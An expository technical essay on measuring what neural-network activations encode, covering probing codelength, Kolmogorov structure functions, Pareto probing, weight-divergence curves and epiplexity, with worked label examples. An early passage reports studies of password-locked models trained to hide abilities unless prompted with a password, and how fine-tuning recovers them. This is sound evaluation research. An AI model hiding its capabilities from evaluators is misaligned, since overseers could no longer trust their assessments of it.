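The inference is stronger when the skill contains more information than the training could have supplied. Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions about unrelated facts, then answers all of them correctly after one 200-bit demonstration. The answers contain 2,000 bits, and no short rule produces them from the questions. Barring a negligible chance of lucky guessing, at least 1,800 bits must have come from the model. Perfect scores on 1,000 multiplication problems would be weaker evidence, because a short program gives all the answers.

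If the length of the rule is unknown, researchers can give the same training to a control model that lacks the relevant background. If both models need about 17 bits, the background contributed little. If the control needs 10,000 bits and the original model needs 100, the original model's background supplied something important, though it could be only a component of the skill, as in the multiplication experiment.

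Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so the models certainly had the hidden skills. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to fully restore a hidden ability without the password. Training on one hidden ability also restored others, even some locked with a different password. Improvement on these other tasks is better evidence of prior knowledge than improvement on the trained task, because demonstrations of one task usually contain little information about the answers to another.

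Needing many bits also doesn't reliably show that the model lacks the knowledge. A model may need many labels because the output format is unfamiliar or the learning rate is poor. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may fail to bring out hidden abilities when good demonstrations are unavailable, for example because the model is more capable than the people writing them. In *The Elicitation Game*, which also tested models with password-protected abilities, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability on a code-generation task, so a researcher who tried only prompting would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

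## Structure functions: the best fit at every level of complexity

V-information and two-part codes each reduce the trade-off between a decoder's complexity and its fit to one number. In 1974, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed representing the whole trade-off as a curve.

Kolmogorov defined the curve for a single string of bits and assumed nothing about the process that produced it. The only written record he left is a short abstract, and for a long time people wondered why he had chosen this function. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, quote the information theorist Tom Cover, who remembered spending "many long hours" trying to understand the motivation. Their theorems, proved about thirty years after Kolmogorov's proposal, explained much of it.

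### Sets as models

In Kolmogorov's proposal, a model of a string *x* is a finite set *S* of strings that includes *x*. The complexity of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of *S* and then halts. Someone who has the set can pick out *x* by its position in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function is

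h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.

The structure function of *x* at α is the smallest number of bits still needed to identify *x* after a program of at most α bits has supplied a set containing it.

Let *x* be a 2,000-bit string that consists of "10" repeated 500 times, followed by 1,000 coin tosses. Suppose that describing the set of all 2,000-bit strings takes 20 bits, and describing the set of those that begin with the repeated pattern takes 50. (The real figures depend on the programming language.) Identifying *x* then takes another 2,000 bits with the 20-bit model, and another 1,000 with the 50-bit model. After that, each further bit of model can fix at most one coin toss, which halves the set. The curve therefore falls by one bit for each bit of model beyond 50, and reaches zero at 1,050 bits, when the set contains only *x*. Since coin tosses have no shorter description, 1,050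 bits is also K(x).

A description of *S* followed by the position of *x* in it is a two-part code for *x*. This code can't be shorter than K(x), apart from a constant, so the curve never falls below the sufficiency line, K(x) − α. Where the curve reaches the line, the two-part code is as short as the shortest possible description of *x*, and the set is a sufficient statistic. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. In the example, it is the set that takes 50 bits to describe. Those 50 bits describe the structure in the string, and the other 1,000 bits are noise.

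The name comes from classical statistics, where a statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. The number of heads is sufficient because, once we know it, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias. In Kolmogorov's version, the model is the set of all sequences with the observed number of heads. For 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the count takes about 10 bits and the position in the set takes 876, compared with 1,000 bits for the raw sequence. Kolmogorov's definition applies to one string and one model rather than to averages over many possible datasets, as the classical definition does.

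### Randomness deficiency

A set explains *x* well if *x* is a typical member of it. The randomness deficiency measures how far *x* is from typical:

δ(x | S) = log₂|S| − K(x | S).

Here K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* given *S* as input. Most members of a set have no shorter description than their position in it, and only about one member in 2ᵏ can have a deficiency of more than *k* bits. If the deficiency of *x* is small, *x* has every simple property that nearly all members of the set share.

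In the example, a program given the set of all 2,000-bit strings needs 30 bits for the pattern and 1,000 for the coin tosses. The deficiency is 2,000 − 1,030 = 970 bits, because a string that begins with 500 repetitions is very untypical of 2,000-bit strings. For the 50-bit set, the deficiency is zero.

970 bits is also the height of the curve above the sufficiency line for a 20-bit model, where the curve is at 2,000 and the line is at 1,030. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the two quantities always agree.

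### Three theorems about the curve

Write β_x(α) for the smallest deficiency that *x* has in any set of complexity at most α, and λ_x(α) for the length of the shortest two-part code that uses such a set. The main theorem is

β_x(α) = h_x(α) + α − K(x) = λ_x(α) − K(x),

up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the length of *x*. Whoever finds the shortest two-part code within a complexity limit has therefore also found a model that fits as well as any within that limit. Most results about statistical methods hold with high probability and for data from an assumed source. This one holds for every string, whether or not any of the sets is the true source.

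The theorem is not obvious, because a set can fit a string perfectly and still give a bad code for it. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) consider a random string *x* of *n* bits and the set of all *n*-bit strings except *y*, another random string. The string *x* is an entirely typical member of this set, but a description of the set has to specify *y*, so the two-part code is about *n* bits longer than necessary.

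Their proof shows that a better set always exists in such cases. For any set, the excess length of the two-part code is larger than the deficiency by K(S | x), the number of bits it takes to describe *S* to someone who has *x*. Suppose this is *k* bits. Then *x* must belong to about 2ᵏ sets of the same size and complexity, since otherwise we could list those sets and specify *S* by its place in the list in fewer than *k* bits. A string that belongs to that many sets also belongs to a set of the same size whose description is *k* bits shorter. In the example, there is one set for each possible *y*, and the better set is the set of all *n*-bit strings.

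The result requires the second part of the code to be log₂|S| bits long, even when *x* has a shorter description within the set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a string of *n* zeros. If the second part were only K(x | S) bits long, the set of all *n*-bit strings would look as good as the set that contains only *x*, because a very short program prints *n* zeros given either set. Probing likewise uses −log₂ *p* bits for each label, however regular the list of labels is.

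A second theorem describes which shapes the curve can take. The sum h_x(α) + α can't rise as the model gets more complex, apart from logarithmic terms. Within that limit, every shape with a simple enough description belongs to some string, so two strings with the same length and the same complexity can have very different curves. A string like the one above is at one extreme, with a curve that reaches the sufficiency line early. Kolmogorov called such strings "probabilistically random" if they had no simple definition. At the other extreme, the curve stays far above the line until the set contains only *x*. Vereshchagin and Shen call these strings antistochastic and report that if we erase all but K(x) of the bits, in any positions, the remaining bits and a very short hint are enough to recover the whole string.

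The third result, proved by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, is that no algorithm computes h_x to any reasonable precision. We can approximate h_x(α) from above by running all programs of up to α bits in parallel and recording the smallest set containing *x* that any of them has printed so far. The log of that set's size never increases and eventually reaches h_x(α), but we can't tell when, because a program that is still running may print a smaller set. The best deficiency, β_x, is even harder to approximate, since no algorithm can approach it steadily from above or from below. No algorithm finds the minimal sufficient statistic either, even given both *x* and K(x).

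### From strings to labels

Sets of strings are nearly interchangeable with decoders that output probabilities. Vereshchagin and Vitányi consider a predictor that gives a probability for each bit of *x* after seeing the earlier bits. Its loss is the codelength of *x* under these probabilities. They show that the least loss among predictors of complexity at most α equals h_x(α), up to logarithmic terms. To turn a set *S* into a predictor, we give each possible next bit a probability equal to the fraction of members matching the earlier bits that continue with it. The predictor's loss on any member of *S* is exactly log₂|S|. Conversely, we can turn a predictor into a set of at most 2ᵐ strings by taking those on which its loss is at most *m* bits.

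Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define a structure function for a dataset D of *N* inputs *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*:

S_D(t) = min { −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) : K(p) ≤ t }.

The structure function at *t* is the least total loss of any decoder with a complexity of at most *t* bits. For example, suppose the data are photographs of airplanes and fireplaces. A very simple decoder can count blue pixels and get many of the labels right. To do better, a decoder needs a longer description of how airplanes differ from fireplaces, since a fireplace may be painted blue. Once a decoder has captured everything that the examples share, the only way to reduce the loss further is to memorise the labels it still gets wrong.

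In this definition, the decoder computes the probability of each label from that label's own input. If *p* could use all the inputs together and assign a probability to the whole list of labels, as in Kolmogorov's version for strings, the key in the enciphered case would count as noise. A short program could decrypt all 4,096 examples with every possible key and give each key's list of labels a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. The true list would then take 128 bits to encode, so the curve would reach its sufficiency line almost at once, with a program that doesn't contain the key.

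A decoder that receives one example at a time cannot do this. For any single example, about half of all keys give the label yes, so averaging over the keys gives even odds. The decoder can predict the label only if its description includes the key. Achille and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: for some datasets, the joint code is very short in any order of the examples, while the total for decoders that receive one example at a time can be arbitrarily large. The joint code can also be short because of the order of the data. If all 2,048 examples of one label come before all 2,048 of the other, about 22 bits are enough to send both counts, which determine every label, however hard the concept is.

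Random labels give a straight line with a slope of −1, so each extra bit of decoder length reduces the loss by one bit. A typical list of *N* random labels with *k* equally likely values can't be compressed, so the decoder's length and its loss must add up to at least about *N* log₂ *k* bits. With a decoder of *t* bits, the loss therefore can't go below about *N* log₂ *k* − *t*. Memorising reaches this limit, because *t* bits can store *t* / log₂ *k* of the labels.

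Achille and colleagues assume for this argument that the decoder can look up each input's number in the dataset. Without this, it would have to recognise the memorised examples from their content. A decoder can also memorise less directly, by doing slightly better than chance on all the examples. The accuracy limit of about 56 percent for a decoder with 41 bits of capacity falls on the same line, since that accuracy on 4,096 balanced labels saves about 41 bits.

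Every curve ends with a stretch of slope −1, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the decoder at which this stretch begins. For random labels, this decoder assigns equal probability to every label. Achille and colleagues describe random labels as complex to memorise but trivial to learn. Codelength alone doesn't distinguish tasks that are hard to memorise from tasks that are hard to learn, because it is large for both.

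### From inputs to activations

Achille and colleagues define the structure function for a network's inputs. We can extend their definition to a layer, which they do not do themselves, by replacing each input *xᵢ* with the activations *rᵢ* that the layer computes for it. Saying that the layer encodes a concept then means that the loss curve falls far below the memorising line while the decoder is still short.

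V-information and the two-part code both correspond to features of this curve. If V is the set of decoders with at most *t* bits, S(t) divided by the number of labels is the V-entropy of the labels given the activations, as measured on the sample. The two-part codelength is the smallest value of *t* + S(t).

If an invertible function *f* turns one layer's activations into another's, we can turn any decoder for the first layer into a decoder for the second by putting a program for the inverse of *f* in front of it. The curve can therefore shift by at most about K(f) bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove the corresponding result for strings. Mutual information stays the same under such a function, so it doesn't measure this shift. The shift is tiny for a rotation with a simple formula, but for a layer with millions of trained weights, K(f) may be so large that the bound allows almost any change.

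### The four test cases

We can draw the curves using the templates from the two-part code, where 2 bits select a template and further bits fill it in. We also let the even-odds template accept a list of memorised labels, at 1 bit per label. The middle columns give the lowest loss, in bits, for decoders of different lengths.

| Case | 2 bits | 8 bits | 18 bits | 130 bits | 4,098 bits | Loss saved per bit filled in |
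|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 683 |
| Parity | 4,096 | 4,090 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 267 |
| Enciphered | 4,096 | 4,090 | 4,080 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Coin-flip | 4,096 | 4,090 | 4,080 | 3,968 | 0 | 1 |

All four curves start down the same line of slope −1. The first three leave it once the decoder has enough bits to contain the rule, and only the coin-flip curve follows it to the end. The last column divides the 4,096 bits of loss by the number of bits needed to fill in the decoder that removes them. This ratio is also the highest weight, in bits of loss per bit of decoder, at which the decoder is worth using instead of guessing. Achille and colleagues use such a weight to trade complexity against fit, and they prove that for typical random labels no decoder is worth using at a weight above 1.

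With a richer choice of decoders, the drops are not quite vertical. In the enciphered case, a decoder with 127 of the 128 key bits can try both possible keys and make a confident prediction only when they give the same answer. This happens on about half of the examples, so the loss falls to about 2,048 bits. With 20 key bits missing, the candidate keys' predictions almost cancel out, and memorising examples is a better use of the decoder's bits.

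The curve gives more detail than the total when a concept can be read in several ways. Suppose the parity case again has an extra activation that matches the label 90 percent of the time. The curve falls to about 1,920 bits with an 8-bit decoder and to zero with an 18-bit one. The two-part code uses the exclusive-or, for a total of about 17 bits. That total does not show that a decoder less than half as long recovers more than half of the information.

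On a real network, a researcher can only put upper limits on the curve. Finding a decoder with a description of known length shows that the curve is no higher than that decoder's value at that length. Failing to find a better decoder doesn't show that the curve can't be lower. In the enciphered case, a researcher without the key would draw the coin-flip line. Computable substitutes for K make the search manageable, but they change what the curve measures.

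### The halting-problem objection

Vereshchagin and Shen explain a result that casts doubt on the idea that the minimal sufficient statistic contains the meaningful information in *x*. The result involves the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve this problem for all programs.

For a given limit *m*, we can list all strings of complexity at most *m* by running all programs of at most *m* bits in parallel and recording each new output as it appears. We then cut the list into blocks whose sizes are the distinct powers of 2 that add up to Ω_m, the number of strings in the list. A list of 13 strings, for example, gives blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The block that contains *x* is a finite set, so it can serve as a model of *x*. Vereshchagin and Shen call it a standard description.

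For every set that contains *x*, there is a standard description that is no more complex and gives a two-part code no longer than the set's, up to logarithmic terms. But whatever *x* is, a standard description of complexity *i* contains the same information as Ω_i, the number of different strings that programs of up to *i* bits print. Someone who knows Ω_i can run all these programs until they have printed that many different strings, and then knows that the programs still running will print nothing new. Such a model of *x* is therefore mostly an answer to the halting problem for programs of up to about *i* bits.

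If the curve drops steeply just before it reaches the sufficiency line, all minimal sufficient statistics of the string contain the same information as its standard description. In that case, standard descriptions are not just an odd alternative to more sensible models. Vereshchagin and Shen had hoped to use the theory to clean up a scratched old recording, where the minimal sufficient statistic would describe the music and the rest would be noise. But two different recordings could yield the same "music", namely the same Ω_i, which they write "looks like a failure".

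Bauwens (2018), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, examines the question with constant instead of logarithmic error. A minimal sufficient statistic of *x* is enough to solve the halting problem for all programs up to a length that depends on how long the shortest program for *x* takes to run. But for infinitely many strings, it also contains other information amounting to at least a fixed fraction of the string's length. Under a slightly looser definition of sufficiency, the minimal statistic is again equivalent to information about halting. The objection therefore holds at the theory's usual logarithmic precision, but not exactly as stated when only constant error is allowed.

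The objection matters only if the minimal sufficient statistic is long, and for most data it is probably short. Leonid Levin, who proved an early version of the theorem about shapes, told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he never published it because he did not believe that strings with much information about the halting problem "could exist in the world". A theorem supports this view. If a simple program with access to random bits produces a string of *n* bits, the probability that the string's minimal sufficient statistic needs more than α bits is at most 2^−α, times a factor that grows only as a power of *n*.

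This avoids absurd results, but it also means the theory reveals little about the data. If the minimal sufficient statistic of ordinary data is only a few bits long, it is too short to contain halting information or much else. In the joint code for the enciphered labels, for example, a random 128-bit key and a short program produce the labels, so their minimal sufficient statistic is short and the key is counted as noise.

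### Strong models and normal strings

Vereshchagin and Shen also describe a reply that uses a stricter test of whether a model belongs to its string. A short program can compute the relevant standard descriptions from *x*, but it may run forever on other inputs. The stricter test requires a program that halts on every input. The total conditional complexity CT(S | x) is the length of the shortest such program that turns *x* into *S*, and *S* is a strong model of *x* if this length is small.

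Up to small changes, strong models are the sets produced by a simple rule that sorts all strings into groups that do not overlap. One such rule sorts 1,000-bit strings by their number of ones, and another sorts 2,000-bit strings by their first half. The 50-bit set in the first example is a strong model because it comes from such a rule.

The test excludes standard descriptions in some cases. For almost every *k*, some string of 4*k* bits has a strong model with complexity about *k* and about 2²ᵏ members. Every standard description of that string is either not strong or clearly different from this model in complexity or size.

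A string is normal if, at every level of complexity, its strong models do almost as well as its best models of any kind. Every permitted curve is the curve of some normal string, to within an error of order √(n log n) for strings of *n* bits. If the minimal sufficient statistic of a string is strong, a short program that always halts can compute that statistic from any other sufficient statistic. Removing the noise in stages would then give the same model as removing it all at once, as the recording example requires.

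The reply has gaps, however. Some strings are "strange", meaning that their strong models are much worse than their best ones. A strange string of 900 bits can have a complexity of about 600 and a model with 300 bits of complexity and 2³⁰⁰ members, while every strong model misses these figures by about 300 bits, even if we allow the program that computes the model to be 300 bits long. (These numbers ignore logarithmic terms, which are not small for such a short string.) The definitions give no test for whether a particular string is normal, since they depend on quantities that no algorithm can compute. In 2016 Vereshchagin and Shen listed as open whether two models that are minimal among the strong sufficient statistics of the same string can always be computed from each other by short programs that halt on every input. Requiring models to be strong also does not help when the minimal sufficient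 statistic is short and leaves the interesting part of the data in the noise.

For labels, requiring the decoder to see one example at a time deals with that last problem. In the enciphered case, the shortest decoder that gets every label right is about 128 bits long, not counting the template and the decryption routine. Anyone with unlimited time could use this decoder and the activations to compute the labels, then search for the key that produces them. The decoder must therefore contain all the information in the key, which leaves almost no room for facts about halting or anything else.

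Achille and colleagues prove a similar but more general result. Suppose the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and the true probabilities of the labels given the inputs are computable. Then, if the dataset is large enough, with high probability the decoder that outputs the true probabilities is the only one with the shortest total codelength. The same reasoning applies with activations in place of inputs, in which case this decoder describes the relation between the activations and the concept. It contains information about halting only if that relation does. But the result doesn't specify how many examples are enough, and it covers only the decoder with the shortest total codelength. For a few thousand labels, or for the best decoder at some lower level of complexity, these theorems don't rule out a description that has little to do with the concept.

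## Approximations to the structure function that can be computed

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, so drawing a structure function for real data requires another measure of the decoder's complexity. Pareto probing uses the size of a probe's weights or the probe's ability to memorise. A generalised structure function uses the divergence between two distributions over weights. Epiplexity keeps program length but limits the program's running time.

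### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues plot the accuracy of many probes against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. This frontier replaces the structure function and uses accuracy instead of codelength. They compare representations by the area under the frontier up to a maximum complexity. They also recommend publishing the curves, because the area reduces the trade-off to one number again.

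Two of their complexity measures apply to linear probes, which multiply the activations by a matrix W to get a score for each label. The rank of W is the number of independent directions in the activations that the probe uses. The nuclear norm, written ‖W‖\*, is the sum of W's singular values, which measure how strongly W stretches each of those directions. Training minimises

−Σ log p(tᵢ | rᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*,

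and a larger λ gives simpler probes. This penalty amounts to a prior over W, so the objection that results depend on the prior applies here too.

The third measure is the training accuracy that a probe of the same design reaches on shuffled labels. It needs no explicit prior and works for any kind of probe. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, shuffling can give two occurrences different labels, so the probe has to memorise individual examples.

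With the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, the simplest probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from one-hot codes than from BERT or any other representation tested, in all five languages. A word's identity is nearly enough for this task, since a table that returns each word's most common tag is right 86 percent of the time in English. But the comparison also favours the one-hot code because Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot code's word vectors together with the probe, while they kept the other representations fixed. The penalty covers only W, so it leaves out what those word vectors learned.

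The area under the frontier gives a different ranking. For English tags, the area is 0.91 for BERT and 0.85 for the one-hot code. The choice of complexity measure can also change the ranking. For Finnish tags, fastText has a larger area than BERT with the nuclear norm (0.90 against 0.86), a smaller one with rank (0.78 against 0.80), and the same area with memorisation (0.71).

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that tagging was too easy a task and tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They removed the part of a standard parser that combines information across the sentence, so that knowledge of context had to come from the activations. These are the areas for English, with memorisation as the complexity measure:

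| Representation | Part-of-speech tags | Labels for given dependencies | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Random word vectors | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| One-hot | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

BERT's lead over the one-hot code grew from 0.09 for tags to 0.25 for parsing. BERT also had the largest area for parsing in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead, 0.27 to 0.25. When Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of parsing probes by nuclear norm, the one-hot code was still best for the very simplest probes, even though parsing is the harder task.

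Replacing codelength with accuracy causes a problem for the nuclear norm. Dividing every entry of W by 1,000 makes the norm 1,000 times smaller but leaves the accuracy unchanged, because all the scores shrink in proportion and the highest score stays the highest. Linear probes can therefore reach the best accuracy at a norm as close to zero as we like, so the true frontier is flat. The measured curves slope only because training balances the norm against codelength, which gets worse when small weights make the predictions less confident. Plotting codelength instead of accuracy would avoid this problem.

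Rank does not change when W is rescaled, but it is a coarse measure. With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters, so a matrix of rank 1 can express any linear probe. A probe that reads one coordinate in the written-out case therefore counts as no simpler than one that combines all 64.

Memorisation measures the capacity of a probe's design, not the complexity of the trained decoder. Like selectivity, it therefore does not penalise a decryptor with the key built in. Such a decryptor has nothing to train, so it counts as the simplest possible decoder. Pimentel and colleagues distinguish measures of a whole family of probes from measures of one trained probe, and call evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

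### Divergence between weight distributions

Achille and colleagues accompany their exact structure function for labelled data with a version that researchers can estimate. It replaces the single decoder with a distribution Q over a network's weights *w*, and measures complexity by the divergence of Q from a distribution P fixed before anyone sees the data:

S(t) = min { E_Q[loss(w)] : KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ t }.

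The divergence is also the probe's description length in the variational code. If P gives each setting w of the weights a probability proportional to 2^−K(w), and Q puts all its probability on one setting, the divergence equals K(w) for that setting, up to a constant. In practice, both distributions are Gaussian.

To trace the curve, a researcher minimises

E_Q[loss(w)] + β KL(Q ‖ P)

for many values of the multiplier β, which sets how many bits of loss each extra bit of complexity must save. At β = 1 the sum is the variational codelength, so a variational probe like Voita and Titov's already gives one point on the curve. Training the same probe with other values of β would give more.

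This method can miss parts of the curve. In the enciphered case, guessing is best when β is above 32, and the full key is best when β is below 32. A decoder with 127 of the 128 key bits reduces the loss from 4,096 to about 2,048 bits, but no value of β selects it, because either guessing or the full key always gives a lower total.

As in the variational code, a weight takes more bits to encode the more precisely it has to be set. If P is a very broad Gaussian, the best variance for Q in any direction is β divided by the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the loss curves 100 times more steeply in one direction than in another, Q's standard deviation is a tenth as large in the steeper direction, and encoding the weights takes 3.3 more bits there.

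A rule can be short even when many weights have to be precise. In the written-out case, naming the coordinate that holds the label takes 6 bits, but a linear probe also has to keep its other 63 weights close to zero. If P has a standard deviation of 1, giving each of these weights a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 2.6 bits, or 164 bits in total. A P under which most weights are likely to be zero would give a much lower figure.

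Achille and colleagues estimated curves for an image classifier on four real datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used three randomly labeled datasets of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 examples. They trained the network normally, then briefly fine-tuned it with the penalty at different values of β. On the simpler real datasets, the loss fell quickly as the weights held more information. On random labels, it fell slowly and almost in a straight line, as the exact theory predicts.

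Each dataset had a critical value of β above which the network stopped fitting the labels. This value was highest for the simple datasets, lower for complex ones such as CIFAR-100, and lowest for random labels. The three random datasets had about the same critical value despite their different sizes, so the method separates the difficulty of a relation from the number of examples.

In the exact theory, the critical value for random labels is 1. The experiment gave a different value, which Achille and colleagues attribute to their choice of P. The slope at which memorising begins is not known in advance, so anyone applying the method to a probe would have to run it on random labels first and compare the result for the real labels with that one.

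The definition also takes the minimum over every Q in the chosen class, while training reaches only some of them. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, 2018) derives an approximate formula for the probability that training moves a network from one set of weights to another in a given time. One factor in the formula depends only on the start and end points, and the other depends on whether likely paths connect them. Without such paths, training is unlikely to reach the end point, even if the loss is much lower there. For example, a network trained on slightly blurred images may fail to adapt to the sharp versions, although the two tasks are almost the same.

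Estimated curves are therefore only upper limits, as they were for the exact structure function.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, keep program length as the measure of complexity but limit the program's running time. For them, a model of *n*-bit strings is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps. It can compute the probability of any given string, and it can generate strings with those probabilities. For a random string X, let P\* be the program that minimises

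|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average codelength that remains:

S_T(X) = |P\*|

H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P\*(X)].

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with time limit T can extract, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that looks random to that observer. A sequence of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

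The conditional versions, S_T(Y | X) and H_T(Y | X), use programs that receive *x* and return probabilities for *y*. Finzi and colleagues introduce them for tasks such as image classification, where we want to predict labels without modelling the images. X and Y usually stand for a whole dataset, so the entropy grows with the number of labels. If X is a network's activations and Y is the labels for a concept, S_T(Y | X) is the length of the best decoder that runs within the time limit. This use extends their proposal, which they designed for choosing training data.

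Epiplexity replaces the whole structure function with one point on it, the simplest decoder that gives the shortest two-part code. Like the two-part codelength, it leaves out shorter decoders that recover most of the information, but it lets us vary the time limit. Allowing more time can never increase the total S_T + H_T, though it can change how the total divides between the two parts. More time may reveal structure that had looked random, or make a shorter but slower program usable.

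The time limit also removes two difficulties with the exact theory. First, every permitted program halts, so the best one cannot gain anything by solving the halting problem. Second, in the enciphered case, a joint code without the limit could treat the key as noise by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys and averaging the results, but no permitted program has time to do this.

Adding a time limit to the older definitions would not have worked. One of them, sophistication, is the length of the shortest program *p* that halts on every input and prints the string when given some data *d*, where *p* and *d* together must be close in length to the shortest possible description. If we instead compare their total length with that of the shortest description that runs in time T, *p* can be a fixed program that runs *d* as a program and stops it after T steps. This *p* always halts and works for every string, so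 every string has about the same small sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this problem because the second part of its code must take −log₂ P(x) bits and cannot be an arbitrary program.

### Pseudorandom strings and fixed keys

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose that the generator G turns a seed of *k* random bits, U_k, into *n* bits, and that the best fast test has an advantage of at most ε over chance. "Fast" here means that the running time grows at most as a power of the length. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers with such a time limit,

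n − 2 − nε < H_T(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_T(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε,

where *c* is a constant. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most *k*, because the seed determines everything. To an observer with limited time, however, the output looks like *n* random bits with no structure.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test. Suppose a program encodes some strings in at most *n* − *t* bits. Its probabilities sum to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output is one of them with probability at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise the program would be a fast test with an advantage above ε. Summing these limits for *t* from 1 to *n* shows that the program saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. A very short program that gives every string the same probability encodes each one in *n* bits, so a longer program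 can improve on it very little.

In this theorem, the seed is random and the program is chosen before anyone draws it. A program that stores one particular seed is therefore almost always wrong. The enciphered case has a fixed key, which stays the same for all 4,096 examples and for any new ones. A program that stores this key predicts every label. Using the four templates from the two-part code, and a time limit long enough for decryption, the conditional quantities are:

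| Case | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out | 8 | 0 |
| Parity | about 17 | 0 |
| Enciphered, fixed key | 130 | 0 |
| Enciphered, new random key for each dataset | 2 | about 4,096 |
| Coin-flip | 2 | 4,096 |

The third and fourth rows can describe the same 4,096 labels. They differ only in whether the key would stay the same if we drew the dataset again, which we can't determine from a single dataset. If the time limit were too short for decryption, the third row would also become 2 and 4,096.

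Finzi and colleagues themselves use a fixed key in another proof, which shows that epiplexity can grow without limit. They consider random inputs followed by the output of a function with an *m*-bit key. A program that stores the key describes this distribution perfectly in *m* bits plus a constant. A counting argument shows that for some keys, no program shorter than about log₂ *m* bits can be the best one. This guarantee is weak, since the bound is only about 7 bits for a 128-bit key, and the argument doesn't identify any such key.

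### Estimating epiplexity

Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. As in the online code, they describe a network by its training run instead of listing its weights.

The simpler of the two estimates is the regret of the online code, which is the data's codelength under the online code minus its codelength under the final network. On a plot of the loss during training, the regret is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

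Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this is only a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. Also, even if a program of that length produces the network, it may not run within the time limit.

The second estimate uses requential coding, in which a student model generates candidate samples, a teacher model selects among them, and the student trains on the selected samples. The sender and receiver share the student and a random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidates. The sender then transmits only the number of the selected candidate. The selected samples follow the teacher's probabilities. Each step takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, so the messages are short when the two models assign similar probabilities. Together, the messages encode the final student, which the receiver can reconstruct without the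 teacher.

A researcher can measure the code's length without sending anything, by drawing samples from the teacher and adding up the divergences. *Requential Coding* puts the computation at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training when the teacher and student have the same design. Finzi and colleagues report that the method is typically 2 to 10 times slower in practice. Their loss-curve estimates were usually several times larger than the teacher–student ones, but the two mostly ranked datasets similarly.

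The guaranteed bound in *Requential Coding* adds at most 5.21 bits per step, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the divergence. This overhead is negligible for a language model that trains on a million tokens per step, but it matters for small probes. A probe trained on 4,096 labels in 16 batches could have 83 bits of overhead from the constant alone, about ten times the 8 bits of the two-part decoder in the written-out case.

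Finzi and colleagues applied the teacher–student estimate to web text, chess games and small images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the high epiplexity of text helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks.

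### Time to run and time to find

Limiting a program's running time does not limit the time needed to find the program. In the enciphered case, a decryptor that contains the key takes a tiny fraction of a second per example, so any reasonable time limit permits it. But trying every possible key would take about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second. The definition of epiplexity still gives 130 bits of structure and no randomness.

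Finzi and colleagues criticise V-information on this point because it limits the time to use a decoder but not the time to find one. They describe their own approach as a single bound on both, and their estimates do bound both. For a network with *N* parameters, *D* training tokens and *M* tokens of data to encode, they count 6*ND* operations for training and 2*NM* for encoding, and require the sum to stay within the limit. But their formal definition has no separate term for training. It permits any program that runs fast enough, including one with the key written in by hand.

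The definition and the estimates therefore give different results for the enciphered case. A trained network would fail to predict the labels, so the estimates would be close to 0 bits of epiplexity and 4,096 bits of entropy. Even the estimates count only part of the search. They include the training run that the receiver repeats, but not the runs that the researcher discarded or the training of the teacher.

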